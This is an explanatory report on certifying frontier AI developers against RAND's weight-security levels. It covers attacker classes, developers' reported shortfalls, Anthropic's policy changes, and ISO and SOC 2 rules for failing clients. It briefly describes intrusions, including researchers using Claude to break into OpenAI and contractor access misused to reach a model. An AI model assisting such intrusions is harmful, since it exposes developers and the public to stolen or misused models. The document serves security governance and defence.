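# What a certifier should do when no frontier AI developer can meet the security standard

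## The security levels, the parties to a certification, and the choices open to a certifier

In certification, an independent body, the certifier, checks an organisation against a written standard and says publicly whether it conforms. Buyers and regulators rely on certificates for food, electrical goods and computer systems. More recently, researchers and legislators have proposed similar checks for companies that develop artificial intelligence, partly to show that outsiders cannot steal their models.

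The security levels concern the protection of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection, and the top two describe defences against state attackers. By late 2026 no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its time, had those defences. A certifier that applied the top two levels strictly would fail every applicant, and it is not obvious what it should do about that.

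### What a thief gains from model weights

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals a model's weights still needs the computing power to run it and its architecture (the layout of the network), which may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights. The thief doesn't need the training data, the researchers or the long training run.

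A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the theft of weights with the theft of know-how. A stolen training method helps only a group that has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Stolen weights work at once, without the developer's monitoring, and the thief can retrain them for other purposes. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the security of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the danger that hostile actors could use the companies' models without supervision and get around their safety mechanisms.

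Nobody can recall a leaked model. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model in 2024, and arguably two. After a theft, the certifier can withdraw its certificate and the developer can fix the weakness, but neither step recovers the stolen copy. A wrong approval therefore does more harm here than in fields where manufacturers can recall a faulty product.

One advantage for the defender is that weights run to terabytes and most staff never need to read them in full. An engineer, by contrast, can memorize an architecture. The scale therefore covers only the theft of weights, and it excludes models with published weights, since guarding one copy of a public file is pointless.

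### Five classes of attacker, five levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier developers. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that should withstand attacks in the class with the same number. The definitions below follow the wording that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

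| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Up to $1 million |
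| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The last two rows both include states, but they differ in how high a priority the state places on getting the weights. A top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only its few highest-priority operations.

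To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, equipment suppliers, electromagnetic signals leaking from a machine, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned defences against each vector to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on it, and later adjusted for how defences interact. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which partly explains why the step from SL3 to SL4 is so steep.

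The levels are cumulative. SL3 requires a developer to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, harden the software those people use, and maintain two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, a completely isolated network for the weights except in production use, and protection equal to that given to the most secret US government information. A certifier cannot simply average the results, because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a developer with superb software security could still lose the weights if its staff can be bribed.

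Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations in its class. Even a perfect SL5 certificate would therefore show only that such a claim is plausible. In 2024, RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that it would probably take help from the national security community. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3, according to security reviews that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays from the Financial Times.

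The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A certifier that enforced the SL5 list to the letter would therefore be requiring measures that some experts consider unnecessary and others consider insufficient.

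### Who does what in a certification

Certifying organic milk involves all the usual parties. A public authority or an association writes the rules for organic farming. The certifier decides whether a farm meets them and may use the label. It bases that decision on the findings of an auditor, who visits the farm, looks at the feed and reads the records. An accreditation body checks whether the certifier has competent auditors and stays independent of the farmers who pay its fees. A regulator has the legal power to punish a farmer who puts the label on ordinary milk. The shopper is the relying party, who acts on the certificate without being able to inspect the farm.

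Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which also includes testing and inspection. Some auditors work without a certifier and issue an attestation, a signed opinion on a company's claims. The opinion may be favourable, qualified or adverse, so an attestation can describe a failure, which a plain certificate cannot.

Computer security has the same chain of roles. The State of AI, an online publication, gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, a common standard for managing information security. A certification body issues the certificate, and a national accreditation body vouches for the certification body. The publication adds that no such chain backs frontier developers' classifications of their own models' capabilities.

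No one appears to issue certificates against the five security levels. RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and meant them to inform security teams. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found no industry body large enough to run a scheme, and judged the field's security standards underdeveloped. They sketched three hypothetical schemes that draw on the levels. A more detailed standard for SL5 exists only as a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). Under that draft, a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager, rather than an outside certifier, would accredit its secure facilities. *The Frontier Act*, a US bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would bring in licensed outside assessors, called independent verification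 organisations (IVOs), to review how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk.

The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic cannot replace a certificate, because they reached the public through two unnamed people and a newspaper. A relying party cannot see who did the checking or which list of measures they used. Mitch and colleagues point out that the public would bear most of the harm from a stolen model. Unlike a shopper who chooses to buy milk, some of the people relying on the certificate will never have dealt with the developer.

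### Four reasons why everyone may fail

Applicants can fail for quite different reasons, and a certifier that has seen several fail would want to know which reasons apply.

The technology needed to meet the standard may not exist. In 2024 RAND thought it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products, and several of its SL5 measures still needed development. A more recent draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires AI chips that can shut out a compromised host computer, but memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's processor, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. The draft also requires developers to screen incoming data for hidden attacks. No one can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated adversary, so the draft tells developers to quarantine the data and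 invest in research. A developer could fully satisfy that requirement and still be exposed. For personnel vetting, the methods exist but governments hold them, and the draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without new legal powers or a government partner.

A second possibility is that the means exist but cost too much. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, gives two reasons why companies will not spend enough by themselves: they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a compromise, and a company that pays for security when its rivals do not will fall behind them. Some of the burden is not financial. Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access drops to roughly the low tens, while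 others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Calling security too expensive is a judgement about what the protection is worth, and an applicant has an interest in presenting a heavy burden as an impossibility.

Even with unlimited funds, a developer that started in 2026 would fail an SL5 inspection in 2027, because secure buildings and chips with new security features take years to produce. Buyers who want those features also have to approach the chip manufacturer before the design is settled. Thiergart and colleagues aim for a developer to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

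The last reason is that a developer might have the defences but find nobody able to confirm it. Nevo argues that commercial penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, cannot replicate the most advanced state techniques, and proposes quarterly exercises led by the US National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI companies also lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. When a developer goes uncertified for lack of qualified assessors, the missing certificate is not evidence of how safe its weights are.

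At SL5, all four reasons seem to apply together. The mix changes at lower levels. SL2 consists mainly of good industry practice, so missing technology could hardly excuse a failure to meet it. The reasons can also differ between requirements at the same level. For example, a developer may lack a suitable chip because nobody makes one, and lack a guarded building because the developer started late.

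### The choices

A certifier whose applicants all fail has six broad courses open to it, some of which can go together.

- It can refuse. It records each nonconformity (a documented failure to meet one requirement) and issues no certificate.
- It can certify on conditions. The developer receives approval along with a remediation plan, a dated list of open failures and the steps to close them, and the approval lapses if the dates pass. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the dates in such a plan with 90 days for moderate problems and 30 for critical ones.
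- It can grade, certifying the level that the developer has in fact reached. One of the schemes in Mitch and colleagues has three tiers for federal use, equivalent to SL1 to SL3, SL4 and SL5. On present evidence the upper two would be empty.
- It can grant an exception, which lifts one requirement, usually until a set date and in return for a compensating measure, meaning a substitute safeguard.
- It can extend the deadline. The requirement stays as it is and applicants get longer to meet it. Unlike conditional certification, an extension need not give anyone a certificate in the meantime.
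- It can ask for a revised standard, reporting to whoever wrote the requirement that no one is able to meet it. RAND expected its own benchmarks to need corrections over time.

The certifier cannot make all of these choices alone. It can award grades only if the scheme has them, the legislature or the regulator controls any deadline set in law, and certification rules restrict what a certifier may sign while failures remain unresolved.

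A certifier also decides how much to publish, whichever of the six choices it makes. It might list only the certificates in force, or also name the developers it refused, or give the reasons for refusal down to the individual missing defence. It might also publish only totals, without names. The schemes in Mitch and colleagues use several of these approaches. The industry-run scheme keeps a public register of certified developers. The government-run scheme publishes an annual report on common gaps that identifies no company, along with a list naming those that failed to comply.

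Reporting results anonymously does not conceal who failed if every frontier developer fails. Readers of a report that four of ten firms failed can't tell which four, but there are so few frontier developers that a report that all of them failed identifies each one. An empty register is nearly as informative, though readers can't tell from it whether a developer applied and failed or never applied.

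## How far frontier developers are from the standard

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that state-backed hackers, including Chinese ones, could still breach the defences around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters relayed the story in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* but could not verify it, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

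A rating of "at or just below" SL3 is awkward for a certifier, because a company at SL3 would pass an SL3 assessment and a company just below it would fail. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) uses "below" in its summary and "at or below" in the article itself. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3. These accounts differ by a fraction of a level, and none puts a developer at SL4.

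### The reviews and Anthropic's objection

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments. According to Faisal, it said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Outsiders can read what a company publishes, talk to people who have worked there and probe its internet-facing systems. But they can't check whether a second employee approves each request to read the weights, or how many staff are exempt from that rule.

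RAND's lack of access could have made its rating of Anthropic too low or too high. RAND may have overlooked defences that Anthropic keeps secret, or given credit for controls that look sound on paper but fail in practice. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust the rating's precision, but it doesn't show that the true level is higher. It also matters only for SL3, because Anthropic accepts that it has not secured its weights against the attackers that define SL4 and SL5.

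### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic grades its protections on its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), part of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 is a separate standard from SL3, despite the similar name, and also covers users' attempts to misuse a model. In February 2026 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company describes a programme that protects weights against most non-state attackers, such as cybercriminals and corporate spies. It puts three groups out of scope:

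- "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us";
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks on zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about);
- insiders who have access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it.

The explanation is blunt. Defending against sophisticated insiders and state attackers, Anthropic wrote, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

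Anthropic took the same position in its next report, in August. According to Faisal, the company said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, that no frontier developer met the bar, and that Anthropic was investing heavily to do so. This is good evidence about Anthropic, which had an incentive to present its security favourably. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because Anthropic presumably can't see inside their systems any better than RAND could see inside Anthropic's.

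The exclusion of insiders may also explain the rating of "just below SL3". RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders with real access to the company's systems, as well as crime syndicates, but ASL-3 does not cover the employees who can get near the weights. A certifier that applied SL3 as written could record this gap as a nonconformity, however good the other defences were. The press accounts give no reasons for the rating, though, so the match may be a coincidence.

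### How Anthropic's own standard moved

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its new ASL-3 protections as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the policy then in force, version 2.2, which required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This requirement covered attacks by terrorists, criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes with broad targets, but not by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

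That exclusion remained in 2026, but the reason for it changed. In 2025 the policy left out state attackers because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". On that reasoning, a state that already has weapons scientists gains little from stealing an AI model that can help a beginner. By February 2026 Anthropic attributed the exclusion to what it had not yet achieved. This change matters to a certifier because a certificate can reasonably leave out an unnecessary defence, but somebody ought to record the lack of a necessary one as a failure by the developer.

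Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Anthropic met even its own standard in May 2025, because the company wrote the standard, revised it on 14 May and declared the protections active in the same month. It did publish a good deal of evidence. It described some of its more than 100 new controls and named several certifications it held, including ISO 27001. It also reported that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements.

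A sceptical auditor would have questioned several points in the same document. According to the policy, Anthropic was expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees on security. It reported 5.2 per cent and counted the requirement as fulfilled, but the figure included people in "security-adjacent" roles. It called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary", and its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", without saying how many there were. None of this proves that the company fell short, but it decided for itself whether the open exceptions were minor or major, which the certifier would have done in an ordinary certification.

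Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, changed what Anthropic was promising. Earlier versions had committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the most dangerous capabilities, the company's own plan and its recommendation are a long way apart:

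- For models that could help to produce novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
- For models that could automate research in fields such as AI or weapons development, it again recommends roughly SL4. Its own plan is to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, which is a promise to do research and not a promise to reach a level.

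Anthropic justifies the split by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company paused to build defences and the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is strongest for a full pause, which is Anthropic's example, and less convincing for security work that a company can do while it continues training models. However, according to Mehta, Rosen thinks the necessary security measures could slow the development of new models.

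Under the policy, Anthropic also aims to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. To be confident, it would need reliable information about those developers' security, which a certifier with access to all of them could supply. Anthropic suggests that independent standards bodies and auditors might review developers' safety arguments until regulation is in place.

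Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the wording of the SL4 recommendation but changes the description of the capabilities that trigger it.

| Capability that triggers the SL4 recommendation | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | The model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
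| Automated research | The model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation |

The newer wording on weapons looks harder to meet, so the SL4 recommendation might apply to a model later than under the old wording. Anthropic did this openly, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists both changes in its table of contents. Still, if a certifier relied on a developer's own triggers, a requirement could apply later without any improvement in security. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached neither threshold, so its policy did not yet call for SL4.

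The thresholds also leave out hacking. The ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive cyber capability has no chapter, risk rating or threshold in Anthropic's framework, even though it drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else. A model's hacking ability, however dangerous, would therefore not trigger the SL4 recommendation on its own.

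In version 3, Anthropic also dropped the fixed lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". Developers should instead make a strong argument that theft of their weights won't lead to catastrophe. This approach suits a field where attacks change quickly, but it is harder to certify than a list of controls because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

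### From SL3 to SL4 and SL5

The limits on outgoing data show how much engineering separates the levels. Weights are very large files, so a thief needs either a fast connection or a lot of time. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection out of the secure environment carries at most ten megabits per second. A full copy would then take more than 18 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. In February Anthropic described limits of this kind on its network. An attacker who takes control of the network equipment might be able to remove such a limit, which is why SL4 calls for hardware that physically restricts the flow.

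Anthropic divides its network into segments so that an intruder in a less sensitive part can't easily move to a more sensitive one, but under SL5 the weights would be kept on a completely isolated network, except in production use. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and called its bandwidth limits a step in that direction.

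Some of the remaining work could start at once. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from external networks, tighten their control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Limiting employees' access needs no new technology, although it makes research slower and less convenient. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the developers could do much more and "should frankly be required to". On her account, at least part of the gap comes from spending choices, so a certifier should be slow to accept that an applicant has done everything possible.

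Other work, such as constructing buildings and obtaining chips, has long lead times, so a deadline before 2028 or 2029, the target date of the draft SL5 standard, would mainly test whether a developer had ordered them early enough. The draft may require the US government to help with staff vetting. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies.

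Government help would not guarantee that AI companies reach SL5. The Reuters story on the ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic, published in The Jerusalem Post, also cited a New York Times report that hackers tied to China had probably breached several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not verify that report either. If it is right, some of the institutions that would provide this help have trouble keeping state attackers out of their own systems.

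### Break-ins at the companies

Break-ins show what people managed to do, whatever the documents promised. attacksurfaceai describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group of users reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on the same day Anthropic released it to selected organisations. The group got in through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor.

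Gaining access to a model is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off the access afterwards. So the incident doesn't show that Anthropic would fail a test of weight protection, but it does show that others can get in through a contractor's access, even without a state's involvement. Anthropic had seen the general risk, and in 2025 its ASL-3 document required outside partners that run its models to have equivalent security controls, including protection against insiders. A certifier would want to know whether anyone had checked that contractors with access to the models met a similar standard.

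In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to attacksurfaceai. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) explains in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme.

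An SL3 system should withstand ten professionals for several months, and this case involved only three people. However, breaking into some of a company's systems is not the same as stealing its model weights, which should sit behind further layers of defence. The case does cast doubt on RAND's way of measuring attackers. Its five classes count people, time and money, but AI tools let a small group do work that used to need a larger one. The hackers suspected of breaching the US agencies reportedly used Artex, a tool that automates attacks and lets its users hit several organisations in quick succession. If such tools keep improving, a developer that leaves its defences unchanged could slip from SL3 to SL2, so a certificate would have to expire fairly soon to be meaningful.

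### Self-reports, outside reviews and inside audits

Anthropic's reports contain things that an outsider could hardly have discovered. The best example concerns misuse rather than theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping with biological weapons were not running on a large number of contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August.

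The case also shows the main weakness of self-reporting, which is that a company can report only the failures it has noticed. For eleven months Anthropic had a gap in one of its central ASL-3 safeguards and didn't know, so an honest statement about that safeguard would have been wrong. The security of model weights could have similar gaps, and the first sign of one might be a stolen model.

Readers also have to trust the company's choice of what to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi called the August document a moderately positive sign, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those reported, and had not expected the company to reveal all of them. Some omissions are open and have a good reason, as when Anthropic cited public safety in February for redacting an entire appendix and part of a note on its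 two-person approval rule. But a relying party can't tell whether the redacted text would make the company look better or worse.

Outside reviewers such as RAND don't depend on the company's goodwill, and they can compare several developers on one scale. They are better at setting an upper limit on a developer's security level than at confirming a minimum. If a developer says publicly that its defences don't cover state attackers, a reviewer can conclude without inside access that it hasn't shown SL4. To confirm that the same developer has reached SL3, the reviewer would have to see the controls working.

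An auditor inside the company can do that. It can sample requests to read the weights and check that a second person approved each one. It can also try to send a very large file out of the secure environment to see whether an alarm goes off, or go through the list of exceptions and ask when each will end. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is for evaluators to understand a developer's systems about as well as the developer does. But METR's task is to assess risk, not to certify a security level.

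Evaluators with inside access depend on the developer, which grants that access and often pays for it. Anthropic, for example, is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such work exist yet.

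At SL5, the top of the scale, even a well-funded and fully independent auditor could confirm only that every listed control was in place and working. According to Nevo, commercial testers can't determine whether those controls would stop a top-priority state operation.

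## What certification and audit rules require when a client fails

An AI certifier could borrow procedures for handling clients that fail from two existing traditions. The first is based on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs certifiers of management systems, meaning an organisation's procedures for handling something like quality or information security. ISO/IEC 17065 governs certifiers of products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17011 governs accreditation bodies. The second tradition is attestation, as American accountants practise it. Its best-known product in computer security is the SOC 2 report.

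### What a client must fix before it gets a certificate

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an organisation's first audit has two stages. Auditors first check, mostly from documents, that the organisation is ready, and then test whether its management system works in practice. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017), a national edition with the same text as the international one, requires them to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence. They may not record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement" or suggest a solution. The certifier may not sell consultancy either, because it could end up auditing its own advice. A certifier that found the same gap at every AI developer could therefore describe the gap to each of them but not help any of them close it.

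The auditors also class each failure. A major nonconformity affects "the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results", and a minor one does not. Several minor failures on the same point can add up to a major one. The class decides what has to happen before a certificate can issue:

- For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected it. If the certifier can't do that within six months of the end of the second stage, it has to repeat the stage.
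- For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to review and accept the client's plan.

A client can therefore receive a certificate while it still fails a requirement. European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* includes a 2018 exchange about one such case. A company's management review had left out two topics that the quality standard ISO 9001 requires. The certifier classed the failure as minor and issued the certificate after the company added the topics to its template, but before anyone had used the new template in a review. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, objected that the client had demonstrably not met every requirement, and argued that the 2011 edition of the certification standard would have made this a major failure. The published reply defended the newer rule and called the certifier's decision in such cases "conditional".

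Conditional certification is ordinary ISO practice for small failures, and the US programmes FedRAMP, for cloud services, and CMMC, for defence contractors, have formal procedures for it. But the ISO rule would be hard to apply to a missing core defence. The intended result of SL4 is to stop state-level attackers, and a developer without hardware limits on outgoing data would struggle to show that this gap doesn't affect its ability to stop them.

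Whether a client fails an audit depends largely on who sets the intended result. According to the reply to RvA, two similar organisations may want different results from the same standard. For example, an auditor who measured Anthropic's ASL-3 programme against the programme's own aims would not count weakness against targeted state attacks as a failure. A certifier would need a standard that specifies in advance which attackers a developer must withstand, as RAND's levels do.

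Deciding whether a failure is major or minor also takes judgement, and the client pays the certifier that decides. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists this payment as a potential threat to impartiality. The threat grows when all applicants share one major failure, because the certifier can then issue certificates only by finding a reason to call that failure minor. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this concern is realistic.

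Product certifiers have less discretion. Standards Malaysia's *Checklist to ISO/IEC 17065:2012* (2013) turns that standard's clauses into questions for assessors, and its process for handling failures does not distinguish major from minor ones. The certifier tells the client about every nonconformity, the client may ask for further evaluation to show it has corrected them, and the certifier issues the certificate only once the client fulfils the requirements. Certification also may not depend on how many certificates the certifier has already issued. Read literally, that means a certifier can't pass a client on the grounds that nobody has been certified yet. A list of concrete defences, like the measures for SL4, looks more like a standard for a product or process than one for a management system, so a weight-security scheme might well fall under this stricter rule.

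Both standards also expect a certifier to check, before it accepts an application, that it is competent to do the work. If Nevo is right about the limits of commercial testers, an honest certifier might have to turn down an application for SL5.

### Suspension, withdrawal and narrower certificates

A management-system certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year. If the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or won't allow the audits, the certifier must suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid. In most cases a suspension lasts no more than six months. *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, from DNV, a large commercial certifier, describes suspension as time-limited, ending in either restoration or permanent withdrawal.

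The rules are stricter at renewal. Before the old certificate expires, the certifier has to verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity, and it may not extend the certificate to give the client more time. If a developer lost a defence in the third year, say because its only supplier stopped making a chip, and had not restored it by the expiry date, it would lose its certificate however good its plan was.

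If only part of the organisation fails, the certifier must exclude that part from the certificate. This makes much less sense for model weights than for a manufacturer with one bad factory, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. A certificate that covered a developer's training cluster but not the data centres that run the finished model for customers would be accurate, but a relying party would learn very little from it about the risk of theft. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the stated scope not to mislead, which gives a certifier grounds to refuse a request for such a certificate.

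All these rules deal with one client at a time. If a weight-security standard gained a new requirement that no certified developer met, the certifier would have to notify its clients, check each of them against the requirement and, if the failures were serious, suspend them all. ISO/IEC 17021-1 makes no exception for a failure that all clients share. Whoever runs the scheme would have to grant relief, usually as a transition period. When ISO 27001 changed in 2022, certified organisations had three years to move to the new edition.

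### Who learns about a refusal

A certifier under ISO/IEC 17021-1 must publish its procedures for granting, refusing and withdrawing certificates. It has to disclose much less about individual organisations. If asked, it must say whether a given certificate is valid and give a certified client's name, location, standard and scope. The clause on openness lists the decisions that make up an organisation's "certification status". This list includes grants, renewals, suspensions and withdrawals but not refusals, although refusals do appear in the list of decisions for which the certifier is responsible.

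Almost everything else is confidential. The certifier must tell the client beforehand what it intends to make public, and must keep the rest private unless the client publishes it. PAB's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), which certifiers in the Philippines fill in for their accreditation body, shows that this duty also covers records on organisations that have only applied. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certifier gives the client its reasons for a refusal.

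A certifier does not ordinarily name a refused applicant, and someone who asks about a particular developer will hear only that it has no certificate. A certifier could probably publish refusals if it announced the practice in advance and got each applicant's written consent in the contract. A law could also compel disclosure. Otherwise, a refusal is most likely to become public if the company claims a certificate it doesn't have. The certifier must then act, and publishing the offence is one of the responses suggested in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

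AI developers might ask for even more secrecy than this. The standard allows a client, in exceptional cases, to have the certifier limit access to information about its certificate, such as for security reasons.

Sanctions against certifiers are more public than sanctions against their clients. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to publish suspensions and withdrawals without being asked. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, links to lists of sanctioned organisations on its *Sanctions* page. Between July and September 2026, UKAS imposed total suspensions on five organisations, one of them a certifier, and total withdrawals on two others. It expects that a suspended organisation will usually regain its accreditation within three months. Accreditation bodies must also report a certifier's suspension to an international database of certificates, according to IAF CertSearch's *Suspension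 of accreditation*.

Some details of such publication are unsettled. Accreditation bodies have asked European Accreditation how long the information should stay up and whether a suspension should remain visible after it ends. But the people who run certification already publish failures, though only those of bodies that once held accreditation.

### SOC 2 reports and their four opinions

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for System and Organization Controls (SOC) audits, which licensed accounting firms carry out. The criteria must include security and may also include availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its system, lists its controls, and asserts that they are good enough to meet the criteria. The auditor then gives an opinion on those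 claims.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For model weights, a Type 1 auditor could confirm that a developer has a sensible rule requiring a second employee to approve each request to read them, while a Type 2 auditor would also check a sample of past requests for that approval.

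The auditor can reach any of four opinions.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Possible case in weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The company's claims hold in all important respects | Second approvals are in place and working |
| Qualified | The claims hold except for a specific, important failure | Approvals work, except that contractors can bypass them |
| Adverse | The failures are so widespread that the claims do not hold | Staff throughout the company bypass approvals |
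| Disclaimer | There is too little evidence for any opinion | The company can't produce its access logs |

A Type 2 report also lists each of the auditor's tests and its result. Auditors call a failed test an "exception", which here means a fault they found, not permission to skip a requirement. If 3 of 40 sampled requests had no second approval, the report would give those numbers. Management can respond, for example by explaining that the three requests came during an outage and that it has since changed the procedure. The response usually goes in a separate part of the report, and the auditor doesn't vouch for it.

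A failed test doesn't always change the auditor's opinion, because other controls may still be enough to meet the criterion. A report with an unqualified opinion can therefore include failed tests, and a customer who reads only the opinion will miss them.

There is no reliable figure for the share of SOC 2 reports with a qualified opinion. Nobody keeps a public register of the reports, so any percentage would depend on which ones whoever compiled it happened to see.

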